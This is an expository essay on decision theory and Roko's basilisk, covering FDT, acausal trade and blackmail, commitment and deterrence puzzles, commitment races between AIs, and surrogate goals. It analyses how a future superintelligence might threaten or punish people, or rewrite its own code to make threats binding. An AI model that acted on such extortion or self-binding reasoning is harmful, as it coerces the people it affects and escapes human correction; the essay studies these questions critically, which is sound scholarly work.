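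A superintelligence deciding whether to punish past donors would be in much the same position as Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once he is in the city, he gains nothing by paying. But if he already knows in the desert that he would refuse, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him to die. Travellers who would pay usually survive because they can make the promise honestly.

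An agent that pays in the city, or leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box, is following the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. Decision theorists call this updateless reasoning. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates it from FDT's other unusual feature, a logical notion of causation. A mechanised causal graph represents the agent's decision separately from the rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible observation. A follower of CDT picks the best decision given what she has observed, whereas a follower of FDT picks the best rule without taking her observations as given. Under the logical notion of causation, her choice of rule also settles the rule of every copy of her.

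By combining the two features in different ways, MacDermott and colleagues obtain these verdicts:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Evidential decision theory | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT without updatelessness | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

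Roko's singleton would need both features to count the donor's choice among the things its rule affects. If it accepted logical dependence but took its observations as given, it would see that the donor had kept the money, and punishment would again use resources and achieve nothing. If it were updateless but considered only physical causes, it could choose a rule for how to treat donors, but the rule would have no physical influence on anyone who decided before the singleton existed.

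### Alice and Bob

The LessWrong wiki page *Roko's basilisk* reduces the argument to two agents, Alice and Bob, with Bob living later. Bob does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist.

If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), his threat fails by backward induction. Alice has already chosen by the time he acts, so he reasons that punishing her can't change her choice. Alice can read this in his code, so she keeps her money.

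If Bob follows TDT, he is in the position of Newcomb's player, and Alice is the predictor who has already made her move. She predicts him by working out what his code will do, so in effect she has a copy of it in her head. In the illustrative game between donor and singleton, Alice loses 10 by giving and 50 by being punished, while Bob gains 100 from a gift and loses 40 by punishing her. Bob reasons that if his computation returns "punish her if she left nothing", Alice's model of him returns the same, so she gives, preferring to lose 10 rather than 50, and he gains 100. If his computation returns "do nothing", Alice foresees that too, and he gets nothing. He therefore adopts the policy of punishing, and if Alice predicts him perfectly, he never has to carry it out.

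Punishing can be the better policy for Bob even if her prediction is far from perfect. Suppose she predicts his policy correctly with probability r and gives whenever she expects punishment. Punishing then brings Bob 100r − 40(1 − r) on average, while doing nothing brings him 100(1 − r), because she sometimes gives after wrongly expecting punishment. Punishing is better for him if r is above about 0.58.

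Roko's argument requires Alice's prediction to depend on what Bob would really do. The twins' choices match because they run the same computation, but Alice and Bob are different agents with different goals, connected only by her model of him. If she is simply afraid and would imagine a punisher whatever Bob's code contained, her gift does not depend on his policy, and he can take the money without the effort of punishing anyone. A donor's fear is therefore not evidence of an acausal connection. Whether a real donor could know enough about a singleton to create such a connection is a separate problem.

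The calculation also treats Alice as a mechanism that pays whenever it detects a threat. If she follows TDT as well, her choice is the output of a computation that Bob has to predict. If that output is "keep the money whatever Bob does", he would lose 40 by punishing her and never bring in a gift, so he would have no reason to adopt the policy. Each choice could depend on the other because both agents follow TDT, but this does not settle which of them gives in. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow FDT resist extortion.

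### Why this is not backward causation

Nothing in the story of Alice and Bob travels back in time. Suppose Bob's computation returns "punish", but at the last moment an outside force that Alice could not have foreseen seizes his controls and makes him spare her. If Bob's acts caused Alice's earlier choice, her choice would have to be different. According to TDT it stays the same, because it depended on what Bob's computation returns and not on what his body ends up doing. A causal decision theorist can defend taking both boxes by imagining a similar hidden force that presses the player's button. The player would be $1,000 richer if the force pressed the button for "both" than if it pressed the button for one.

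Yudkowsky wants decision theorists to say that a decision determines an outcome, not that it "changes" one. He discusses a 1974 variant by the science writer Martin Gardner, in which box B contains a large number on a piece of paper and the player wins the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take one box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but he adds that people can't change their own decisions either, since the decision they make is the only one there ever is. In the same way, an act determines the future outcome without replacing an earlier one.

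Likewise, if Alice kept the money, nothing Bob does later can change that. His policy of punishing donors who don't give can benefit him only through those who foresaw it and gave because of it. When he punishes a donor who didn't give, he uses resources to carry out a policy that failed to influence her.

### Trade and threats

Agents who can predict each other might also help each other. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes two agents who each predict what the other wants and do it, although they can't communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. They need not be similar or share any goals, and one may live in the other's future. Suppose one agent mainly needs time for its projects, the other mainly needs space, and each is in a universe rich in what the other needs. If each serves the other's goals, expecting the same in return, both can do better than if each had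 pursued only its own.

One objection to acausal trade is that either agent could cheat by accepting the benefit and giving nothing back. LessWrong's editors reply that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict the betrayal, even one planned for the last moment, and withhold its help. The trade therefore requires agents who are good at predicting each other, and the weaker one must have something worth offering. If this reply is right, a victim could also predict that a threatener planned to relent at the last moment, so the reasoning that makes acausal promises credible may also make acausal threats credible.

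The two still differ in what the victim or partner gains. In a trade, both sides end up better off than if neither had ever considered the other. Alice loses 10 by paying Bob and would have lost nothing if he had ignored her. In LessWrong's description, Bob mixes the two, since he also does things that Alice likes when she pays. If those things are worth 30 to her and he loses less than 100 by doing them, they could agree on the exchange without any punishment.

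Trade and blackmail also differ in how much effort each side will make to be predictable. Partners in a trade both have a reason to make their intentions clear, but a blackmail victim has a strong reason not to study the threatener closely, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014. He asked why anyone would make that effort "in order to give a blackmailing agent an incentive" to carry out its threats. Evidence that two agents could cooperate across time is therefore weak evidence that one could extort money from the other.

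### Objections to acausal influence

FDT requires agents to imagine logically impossible things. If a decision procedure returns "one box" for a given input, it does so as a matter of logic. Supposing that it returned "both boxes" for that input is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 do not add up to 7,336, and there is no agreed way to work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

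One reply is that people already reason from assumptions that may be impossible. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although its falsehood may turn out to be a contradiction. Yudkowsky argues that followers of causal decision theory have a worse problem. When Andy, who follows that theory, imagines taking one box in Newcomb's problem and finding it empty, he imagines two faithful runs of the same computation giving different results, and he is in a position to know that this is impossible. An agent that follows timeless decision theory also imagines impossible worlds while it deliberates, but it doesn't yet know which ones they are.

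This is a good defence in the case of the twins, where everyone can see what follows from supposing a different output. It helps much less with a donor who has only a vague idea of a superintelligence. FDT provides no method for working out whether that idea would have been different if the superintelligence's code returned "spare them", because the formula takes the graph G as given.

MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. A follower of CDT can in principle discover what an act causes by experiment. She finds agents similar to herself, assigns them acts at random in a way that no predictor could foresee, and records the results. Nobody knows what the equivalent experiment would be for logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues instead suggest an updateless form of evidential decision theory, which needs only observed correlations and, they think, differs from FDT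 only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined. But a singleton would have trouble collecting those correlations, because it would need to know how donors' choices varied with the policies of the superintelligences they imagined, and by definition there is only one singleton.

Causal decision theorists can also repeat that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an unfair predictor would reward people for how they reach their decisions, for example by paying anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the player will do, so anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box. This shows that the game is fair, but a two-boxer can agree that it pays to be the sort of person who takes one box and still deny that this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes are full.

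The disagreement is more fundamental when the agent has already seen the outcome. A follower of CDT who expects to face transparent boxes would choose to stop following CDT in such cases, if she could. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious defect, because they think a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use. The causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the result. In their view, it can be rational to bind oneself in advance, and equally rational to take the extra money if one has failed to do so. A singleton that agreed with them might wish it had been bound, before Alice chose, to punish her, but since it wasn't, it would not punish her.

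## Whether a threat can be made binding, and who commits first

A threat can work even if the threatener would rather not carry it out, as long as they have no choice. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining with *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to fight believable, because an enemy who sees the bridge burn knows the army can no longer retreat.

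The same move would make the threat against donors credible. In the illustrative game between donor and singleton, backward induction led the donor to keep the money, because the singleton would only lose by punishing. Suppose instead that a machine punishes every donor who keeps the money, and that the singleton can't switch it off. The same reasoning now leads the donor to give, because giving loses 10 and keeping the money loses 50. The singleton gains 100 instead of nothing, only because it can no longer choose whether to punish.

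Giving up the option to back down helps a threatener only if it happens before the victim chooses and the victim knows about it. An army that burns the bridge behind it won't deter an enemy who doesn't know the bridge is gone. A machine that the singleton builds in 2050 can't influence people who spent their money in 2010 unless they foresaw it.

Most threateners have no machine to carry out the threat for them and must rely on their own resolve. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a rational agent can sincerely intend to do something it expects to have every reason not to do, and whether following through could ever be rational.

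### Intending to retaliate

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka argued that, with so much at stake, it can be right to form the intention even though acting on it would be wrong. But a rational and morally good person can't form it without first corrupting themselves, because they know they wouldn't carry it out.

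A benevolent singleton would face the same difficulty. It counts a victim's pain as a loss, so to intend to carry out its threat, it would have to become less benevolent or less rational. The loss of 40 per punishment doesn't include the harm this change could do. An AI that had made itself callous enough to torture donors would still control the world's future, and it might treat other people callously too.

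### Gauthier's two farmers

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier rejected the split between intention and act, arguing that nobody can consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the actions it requires. If the threat fails, the person who made it still has a reason to retaliate, because the policy was only worth adopting if she was willing to retaliate. He later changed his mind about most threats, though not about promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) explains the difference with two stories about neighbouring farmers.

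In the first story, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida. Once her neighbour has helped her, helping him in return would take effort and gain her nothing. If he can tell that she reasons this way, he won't help her, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational for her to promise to help and then to do so, because making and keeping the promise leaves her better off than never having promised.

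In the second story, the farmers share a lane to the public road. The neighbour, who lives further along it, decides to stop helping with the part they both use, since the other farmer will have to maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into ruin if he stops. If he stops regardless and she carries out the threat, she loses a lane that she would rather have repaired alone. Unlike a promise, a threat has to be carried out only when it has failed, so carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. The reasoning that supports keeping the promise therefore supports breaking the threat.

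Gauthier accepts that an act can be rational even when it brings only harm from that moment on, and he would drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. He argues that a person would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth timed to release the toxin at eight in the morning, to win a million dollars. He concludes that it must be rational to skip the uncomfortable night, decide to drink the toxin, and then drink it. But the person who drinks the toxin ends up a million dollars ahead, while the farmer who ruins her own lane ends up with nothing.

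Gauthier does allow some threats as part of a wider policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Roko's singleton could pass this test with the figures used earlier, which left it 20 ahead when three of the ten donors who had worked out the threat complied. If only two comply, it is 120 behind, and by Gauthier's standard it should not punish the other eight.

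Gauthier also rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the threatener more if they failed than the whole policy could gain. Eternal torture would be such a threat for a singleton that cares about suffering. More importantly, the firm adopts its policy before its competitors set their prices. A singleton that adopts its policy after the donors have chosen gets the same donations as it would with no policy, so if Gauthier compares those two outcomes, the punishments are a pure loss.

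### The bomb and the coconut

Derek Parfit attacked Gauthier's early view in 1984 and continued the argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). In his example, two people live on a desert island and can't deceive each other. One of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he makes the other his slave by threatening to explode it. The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores every threat even when this is disastrous. A threat-fulfiller who knows this has no reason to threaten him.

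Then the threat-fulfiller forgets for a moment and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit agrees that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but denies that it was rational to die for a coconut.

Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later held that a person should act on a disposition only while there is still reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. Parfit therefore changed the story. In the new version, being a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done more good than harm, so even on Gauthier's revised view the man should refuse to hand over the coconut and die minutes before his rescue. Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be useful at the moment of acting. But he would then lose his defence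 of keeping promises, since the retiring farmer no longer benefits from being trustworthy once her crops are in.

In another of Parfit's examples, which he credits to Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational, but under its influence he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good, since the robber saw him take the drug and knows that threats are useless. Gauthier's view implies that the acts are rational because they come from a disposition that it benefits him to have. Parfit thinks that a policy of this kind requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. The philosopher David Lewis had made a similar point about nuclear deterrence,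 agreeing that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but not to retaliate.

Parfit and Lewis have the stronger argument about what "rational" means, but it should not reassure a donor much. The threat-fulfiller still blows up the island, even if doing so is irrational. Punishment would hurt a donor just as much if it were irrational, so the donor needs to know whether the singleton would actually punish.

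Parfit's argument matters more for whether the disposition would last. He points out that once being disposed to ignore threats has become disastrous, it is rational to try to lose that disposition. People may find this impossible, but a superintelligence could presumably edit its own code. It would keep punishing donors long after their gifts had stopped depending on the punishment only if its disposition also prevented that edit.

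### The baron and the countess

Parfit's story depends on who changed last. The slave ends his slavery because the other man had not thought to threaten him against becoming a threat-ignorer. Stuart Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, examined this dependence with a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop at the Singularity Institute. The Countess of Rectitude is having an affair with Baron Chastity, who threatens to reveal it unless she pays him, although the scandal would ruin him as well. In each pair of payoffs, the baron's comes first:

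| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron acts after the countess, so he can choose a tactic, meaning a rule that fixes his response to whatever she does. He has four of them. If she knows which one he has adopted, she can work out her best reply:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Result |
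|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | he reveals | he keeps silent | don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | he reveals | he reveals | don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | he keeps silent | he keeps silent | don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | he keeps silent | he reveals | pay | 10, −10 |

If the baron adopts the blackmail tactic, the countess loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays. No other tactic brings him more than 0, so he adopts this one. For each tactic he considers, he assumes that she already knows he has adopted it, which keeps their predictions of each other from leading to an endless regress.

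Since she pays, the baron never has to reveal anything. Armstrong remarks that the baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace. But the baron can ignore what carrying out the threat would do to him only if she is certain to pay. If she pays with probability p, he gains 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If he lost 1,000 instead of 100 by carrying out the threat, he would need to be about 99 per cent sure that she would pay.

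The result also depends on the assumption that the two reason differently. The countess treats the baron's tactic as fixed and looks for her best reply, while the baron considers how her reply would change with each of his tactics. Yudkowsky called this a superior epistemic vantage. In the simple programs that Armstrong wrote, the countess runs the baron's code until she finds his tactic and then accepts it. The baron checks that she would accept it and tries out all four of his tactics. Armstrong warned that these programs would do badly against other opponents and might never finish running.

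If the countess's refusal is fixed instead, the baron gets −100 by revealing the affair and 0 by keeping silent, so his best option is to leave her alone. The payoffs are the same as before, and only the assumption about whose choice is fixed has changed. Armstrong notes that two agents can't both hold the superior vantage over each other, but a third person can hold it over one of them. For example, the countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, might promise to shoot the baron if he blackmails her.

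In the comments, Yudkowsky said the workshop's point was that the baron can blackmail a countess designed in a particular way, not that blackmail is unavoidable. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Someone replied that no known decision algorithm did this reliably. Another reader complained that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty, since it is extremely hard to convince anyone that you will do something you would clearly rather not do.

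### Whether either of them can be first

One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed the rule "Who precommits first wins." If the baron has already bound himself to reveal the affair, the countess gains nothing by later vowing never to pay, because he will reveal it anyway. Her vow protects her only if he knows about it before he makes his threat.

Another commenter replied that no agent commits first, because an agent's source code determines from the start how it will respond to everything it might learn, including someone else's precommitment. Someone who seems to make a precommitment is only discovering or announcing a fact about their own code.

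Defenders of the original rule pointed out that both people and programs can change. Someone who loses their nerve over a drastic strategy may firmly resolve five minutes later to go through with it next time, and then do so. Similarly, the baron could overwrite his code and destroy every copy of the old version. The reply was that the countess should consider what the old version was like, since it chose to write the new one. If she never pays a baron who rewrote himself to extort money from her, and he can foresee this, he has no reason to rewrite himself.

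By the end, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. Timing matters for a specific vow, such as not paying Baron Chastity, because the countess can make it only once she has thought of the possibility, but it doesn't matter for a general policy that already covers every vow she might hear about. This leaves the original question unanswered. A baron whose code forbids him to relent and a countess whose code forbids her to pay are equally possible, and if they meet, the affair comes out and both lose 100.

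The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can read each other's code. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but the victim might just as plausibly foresee a firm commitment to the threat and give in. The essay also discusses the suggestion that the worse predictor has the advantage. The reasoning is that people are in a better position to commit first, because an AI that can predict them perfectly can verify their commitments, while people who can't read the AI can't verify its commitments.

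### Commitment races

If early commitments bring an advantage, agents will hurry to make them. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could end badly. He considers agents that look only at the consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

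Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. That order can differ between agents. Each agent yields to any commitment that it learns about before making its own. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it has thought very much, when it is also most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo says that adopting an updateless decision theory early is like making a great many commitments at once.

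In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. To illustrate, suppose they are dividing 100 units of energy, and the first AI can use at most 50 while the second can use all 100. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 33 for the first and 67 for the second. If the first insists on 50 and the second on 67, their demands exceed the supply by 17, and each considers the other a bully. He imagines them locked into all-out war.

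He was not certain that the problem was serious, since threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people and a sensible AI might foresee the danger. Against this, he argued that an AI could commit itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and might care less about its reputation. An AI that foresees the danger still has a reason to commit early, because the others may be learning about it.

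*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) offered an answer. An agent doesn't need to hurry, because nobody can put pressure on it until it looks at the other side's commitment. It can therefore think for as long as it likes, commit to a fair demand, and only then look. The same post proposed a rule to keep small misjudgements from becoming disasters. Suppose two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other gets above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with y per cent, then

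y = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − y)

and y is 47. Each loses three points compared with an even split, which is enough to discourage greed but is far from a war.

Commenters under the post discussed agents that turn themselves into "rocks", which never change their demands, so others must accept them or get nothing. One commenter argued that refusing a rock punishes whoever decided to create it. If others treat every rock as the possible work of a greedy designer, agents no longer gain by becoming one. The post's author then found a possible flaw in the original solution. Some agents might become rocks before considering how others would respond. Yielding to them seems sensible, since refusing would not have changed what they became. But if others make that exception, agents can gain by becoming rocks without thinking, and the race to commit starts again. The author thought the commenter's account might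 be better, but was less sure than before that commitment races end fairly.

Other researchers have tried to limit the damage from threats without deciding who should win. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. One version uses a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. For example, an AI that fears for its data centres might start to care just as much about preventing the deletion of a worthless file. Its rivals can then threaten the file instead, and if negotiations fail, no data centre is lost.

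Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. In some cases they found efficient ways to tell whether such an improvement exists, and in others they proved that the problem is computationally hard. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, values the approach because nobody has to agree on what is fair, but warns that AIs may already have locked in commitments that rule it out.

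For donors, a surrogate goal would make Roko's threat less cruel but perhaps more likely. The victims' pain is most of what a benevolent singleton would lose by punishing them. If a harmless substitute frightened donors just as much and cut the singleton's total loss from 40 to 5, it would gain from making the threat if at least 5 per cent of donors complied, instead of 29 per cent.

### What "may have precommitted" can mean

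Roko wrote in 2010 that the singleton "may have precommitted" to punish. It did not exist yet, so it could not have made a vow or removed its own option to back down. His phrase can still be read in more than one way, and each reading makes the threat depend on a different choice.

Roko's talk of precommitment could describe the singleton's design. If an agent's code settles how it will act in every situation, the singleton is precommitted from the moment it exists, and Roko was predicting what kind of program people would write. But by the time they write it, the donors of 2010 will have given or kept their money, and the designers will have no more reason than the singleton to punish them. The designers might still install a policy of punishment accidentally, by building an AI that follows CEV and an updateless decision theory without working out how the two combine. This fits Roko's warning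 about CEV better than the idea of an AI that deliberately binds itself to punish.

The singleton might instead decide, once it exists, to act as if it had been bound all along. A commenter on Armstrong's post recommended that any agent that wishes it could go back in time and commit itself to an act should simply perform the act, which gives it a "free precommitment". A singleton that wished it had been able to threaten the donors would then punish those who kept their money. But it has reason to wish this only if the threat would have led them to give. A donor can apply the same rule, wishing to have been someone whom nobody gains by threatening. Both would then stand firm, and if each does so without regard to the other, the donor suffers and the singleton receives nothing.

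The builders could also make the commitment themselves. They live at the same time as the donors, so they could announce that their AI will punish anyone who gives too little, publish the code and sign contracts to keep it. This would be ordinary extortion by a known sender, and it would need no acausal connection. Once the donations had arrived, the builders would have strong reason to drop the policy, and they could do so unless they had made it impossible to change. Donors could also retaliate by withholding money from the builders, which would make the AI less likely to exist. Nobody at the Singularity Institute made such an announcement, and Yudkowsky said he would have built a different AI.

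Whichever reading is right, the donor acts before the singleton does. That alone doesn't protect the donor, since the countess also acts first and still pays. Like the baron, the singleton can respond to what the donor did, while the donor can't respond to what the singleton does. But the baron also needs the countess to believe in his commitment and treat it as settled. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that commitment is hard to demonstrate when the threatener can act only long after the conflict is over. The singleton can't even carry out a small part of the threat to show that it is serious.

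The singleton therefore holds the superior vantage only over donors who grant it that position, by treating an imagined punishment as fixed and adjusting their giving in response. If a donor will refuse whatever the singleton does, the singleton is in the position of a baron facing a countess who never pays, and the best it can get is 0. But people are less rigid than programs, and a donor who means to refuse may waver. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

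## Whether the person threatened should refuse

Nobody gains by threatening a donor who will never pay. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky claimed an obvious equilibrium in which an agent accepts every acausal trade that benefits it and ignores every attempt at acausal blackmail. A singleton that foresaw this policy might offer donors something they wanted, but it would have no reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet proved this equilibrium exists, and he thought a proof would need a better developed version of timeless decision theory.

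Refusing has become the usual answer among people who defend logical decision theories. They can't simply object that punishment is pointless once the donor has spent the money, because they think an agent sometimes has reason to follow a policy that no longer benefits it.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the policy of refusal with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would ruin both her and her victim if published, costing each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She wants the money but not the scandal, so she first predicts, without error, whether he would pay. She starts the program only if she expects him to, and it then sends him a letter demanding the money.

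A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, because the program is already running and he can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. A follower of evidential decision theory pays for the same reason. The blackmailer started the program because she could foresee that they would pay. Both victims would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse, but by the time they read the letter it is too late to do so.

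A follower of FDT compares what would happen if his decision procedure, which the blackmailer has already examined, returned "pay" or "refuse". He would lose $1,000 if it returned "pay", because she would start the program, and nothing if it returned "refuse", because she would leave him alone. He therefore refuses, and would do so even after receiving the letter, so a blackmailer who predicts him perfectly never sends one.

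Suppose instead that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from nine in every 10,000 people who would refuse. Those nine lose $1,000,000 each, so refusing costs an average of $900. A person who pays always gets a letter and always loses $1,000, so refusing is still slightly better. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent the two policies cost the same, and above it a follower of FDT pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which a follower would pay, but refusing would cost only $110 at that rate, so they probably meant 0.11.) Under FDT, whether to give in to blackmail therefore depends on how well the blackmailer predicts and how much is at stake.

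### Blackmailers with an old copy of the victim

A person who sees the advantage of refusing might resolve to refuse from now on. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called retro-blackmail, in which an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) turns down the chance to do this. The AI has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher threatens it with a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay, which he judges by studying a copy of its original source code. After he has obtained the copy, but before he decides, the AI gets an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it would never pay.

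An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not rewrite its own code. The researcher will base his decision on the old copy, and the AI can't change how that copy behaves by changing itself now. If the copy would have declined the rewrite, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and an AI that had made itself unable to pay would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the AI is certain that the copy would decline, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

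An AI that follows a logical decision theory reasons that the copy faces the same choice and will reach the same conclusion. If it accepts the rewrite, so does the copy, and a researcher who studies the copy will see that threats are useless. More generally, Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a self-improving AI that starts out with CDT will fix its weakness against anyone who studies it later but remain open to extortion by anyone who already has its original code.

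A donor could be in a similar position. Suppose she panicked when she read Roko's post in July and resolved in August never to give in. A singleton might reconstruct her from letters and messages she wrote before August. On a logical decision theory, her resolution still protects her if she would also have made it in July after thinking the matter through. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people hardly need to worry about this, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. That reassurance applies to researchers and blackmailers alive today, but Roko's argument concerns a future predictor.

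### Blackmailers who don't check

In both examples the blackmailer finds out what the victim would do before acting. Suppose that only a share s of blackmailers do this and leave alone anyone who would refuse, while the rest threaten everybody. In mechanical blackmail, a victim who always pays loses $1,000 to each blackmailer. A victim who always refuses loses $1,000,000 to each one who doesn't check, so his average loss per blackmailer is

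1,000,000 × (1 − s)

Refusing costs less than $1,000 on average only if s exceeds 0.999. If two blackmailers in a thousand don't check, refusing costs an average of $2,000, so paying would have been cheaper. More generally, if paying costs d and defying the threat costs D, refusing is better when s is greater than 1 − d/D.

| Example | Cost of paying | Cost of defying the threat | Refusal is better if s exceeds |
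|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| Retro-blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 0.333 |
| Donor, with the earlier figures | 10 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Donor threatened with a far worse punishment | 10 | 10,000 | 0.999 |

The calculation assumes that paying does not attract more blackmailers. If word spreads and people who pay receive ten times as many threats, paying costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, and the figure for mechanical blackmail falls to 0.99. A victim could also try to pay the blackmailers who never check, since they would threaten him regardless, and refuse only those who do. But then every blackmailer would want to look like one who never checks.

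There is at most one singleton, so for a donor s is the probability that it would take her policy into account and spare her if she would refuse. With the earlier figures, s has to be above 80 per cent for refusal to be the better choice. The worse the punishment she imagines, the more certain she has to be, and for eternal torture she would have to be nearly certain.

A benevolent singleton has a strong reason to check whether a refuser is genuine, because it loses 40 and gains nothing each time it punishes one who is. It could also spare genuine refusers and still pressure other donors to give, if it could tell who was only pretending. But it would need to know more than whether a donor kept her money. Someone who kept it because she thought the threat was a bluff might have paid if she had believed it, and a singleton might benefit from a policy of punishing people like her. It is doubtful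 that any records could settle this. Roko's wording also counts against individual checks, because his singleton punishes "all potential donors" who gave too little.

If the singleton applies one rule to everybody, a donor's safety depends on what the others do. If four of the ten donors who have worked out the threat comply, the singleton gains 400 and loses 240 by punishing the other six. If one of the four refuses instead, the singleton still gains 20 overall, so it keeps the rule and she loses 50 instead of 10. If one of the remaining three also refuses, the singleton would lose 120 overall by threatening them, so it has no reason to threaten anybody.

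Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem about voting. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to reach a polling booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that they all follow CDT, nobody goes unless they already expect the other nine to. Followers of FDT vote because each realizes that the others reason the same way. Donors who reasoned alike could protect one another by refusing together. But the donors of 2010 were not copies of one another, and someone who refuses after reading an argument that most of the others have never seen can't count on them to refuse too.

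### When the blackmailer follows the same theory

The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail only reacts to her prediction. Suppose she also follows FDT and considers starting the program regardless of what she predicts. If the victim foresees that policy, refusing no longer prevents the letter, and he does better by paying. She should then start the program even when she predicts that he will refuse, by the same reasoning that led him never to pay.

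The victim's refusal can even be described as a threat to let the program ruin them both if the blackmailer starts it. If she ignores threats, she will ignore this one too. The equilibrium Yudkowsky described in 2010 exists here, because a blackmailer who faces certain refusal does best by not starting the program. But in another equilibrium, she always starts it and the victim always pays, and neither can gain by changing policy alone.

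Functional decision theory (FDT) would settle the matter if a single computation chose for both the blackmailer and the victim, as it would for twins in identical positions. Standing firm would then cost each of them $1,000,000, which is worse than giving in, so a follower of FDT would not refuse every demand. But the blackmailer and the victim have different goals and options, so one standing firm does not logically imply that the other will. To decide what to do, each would need to know how the other's policy would differ if their own did, which FDT does not specify.

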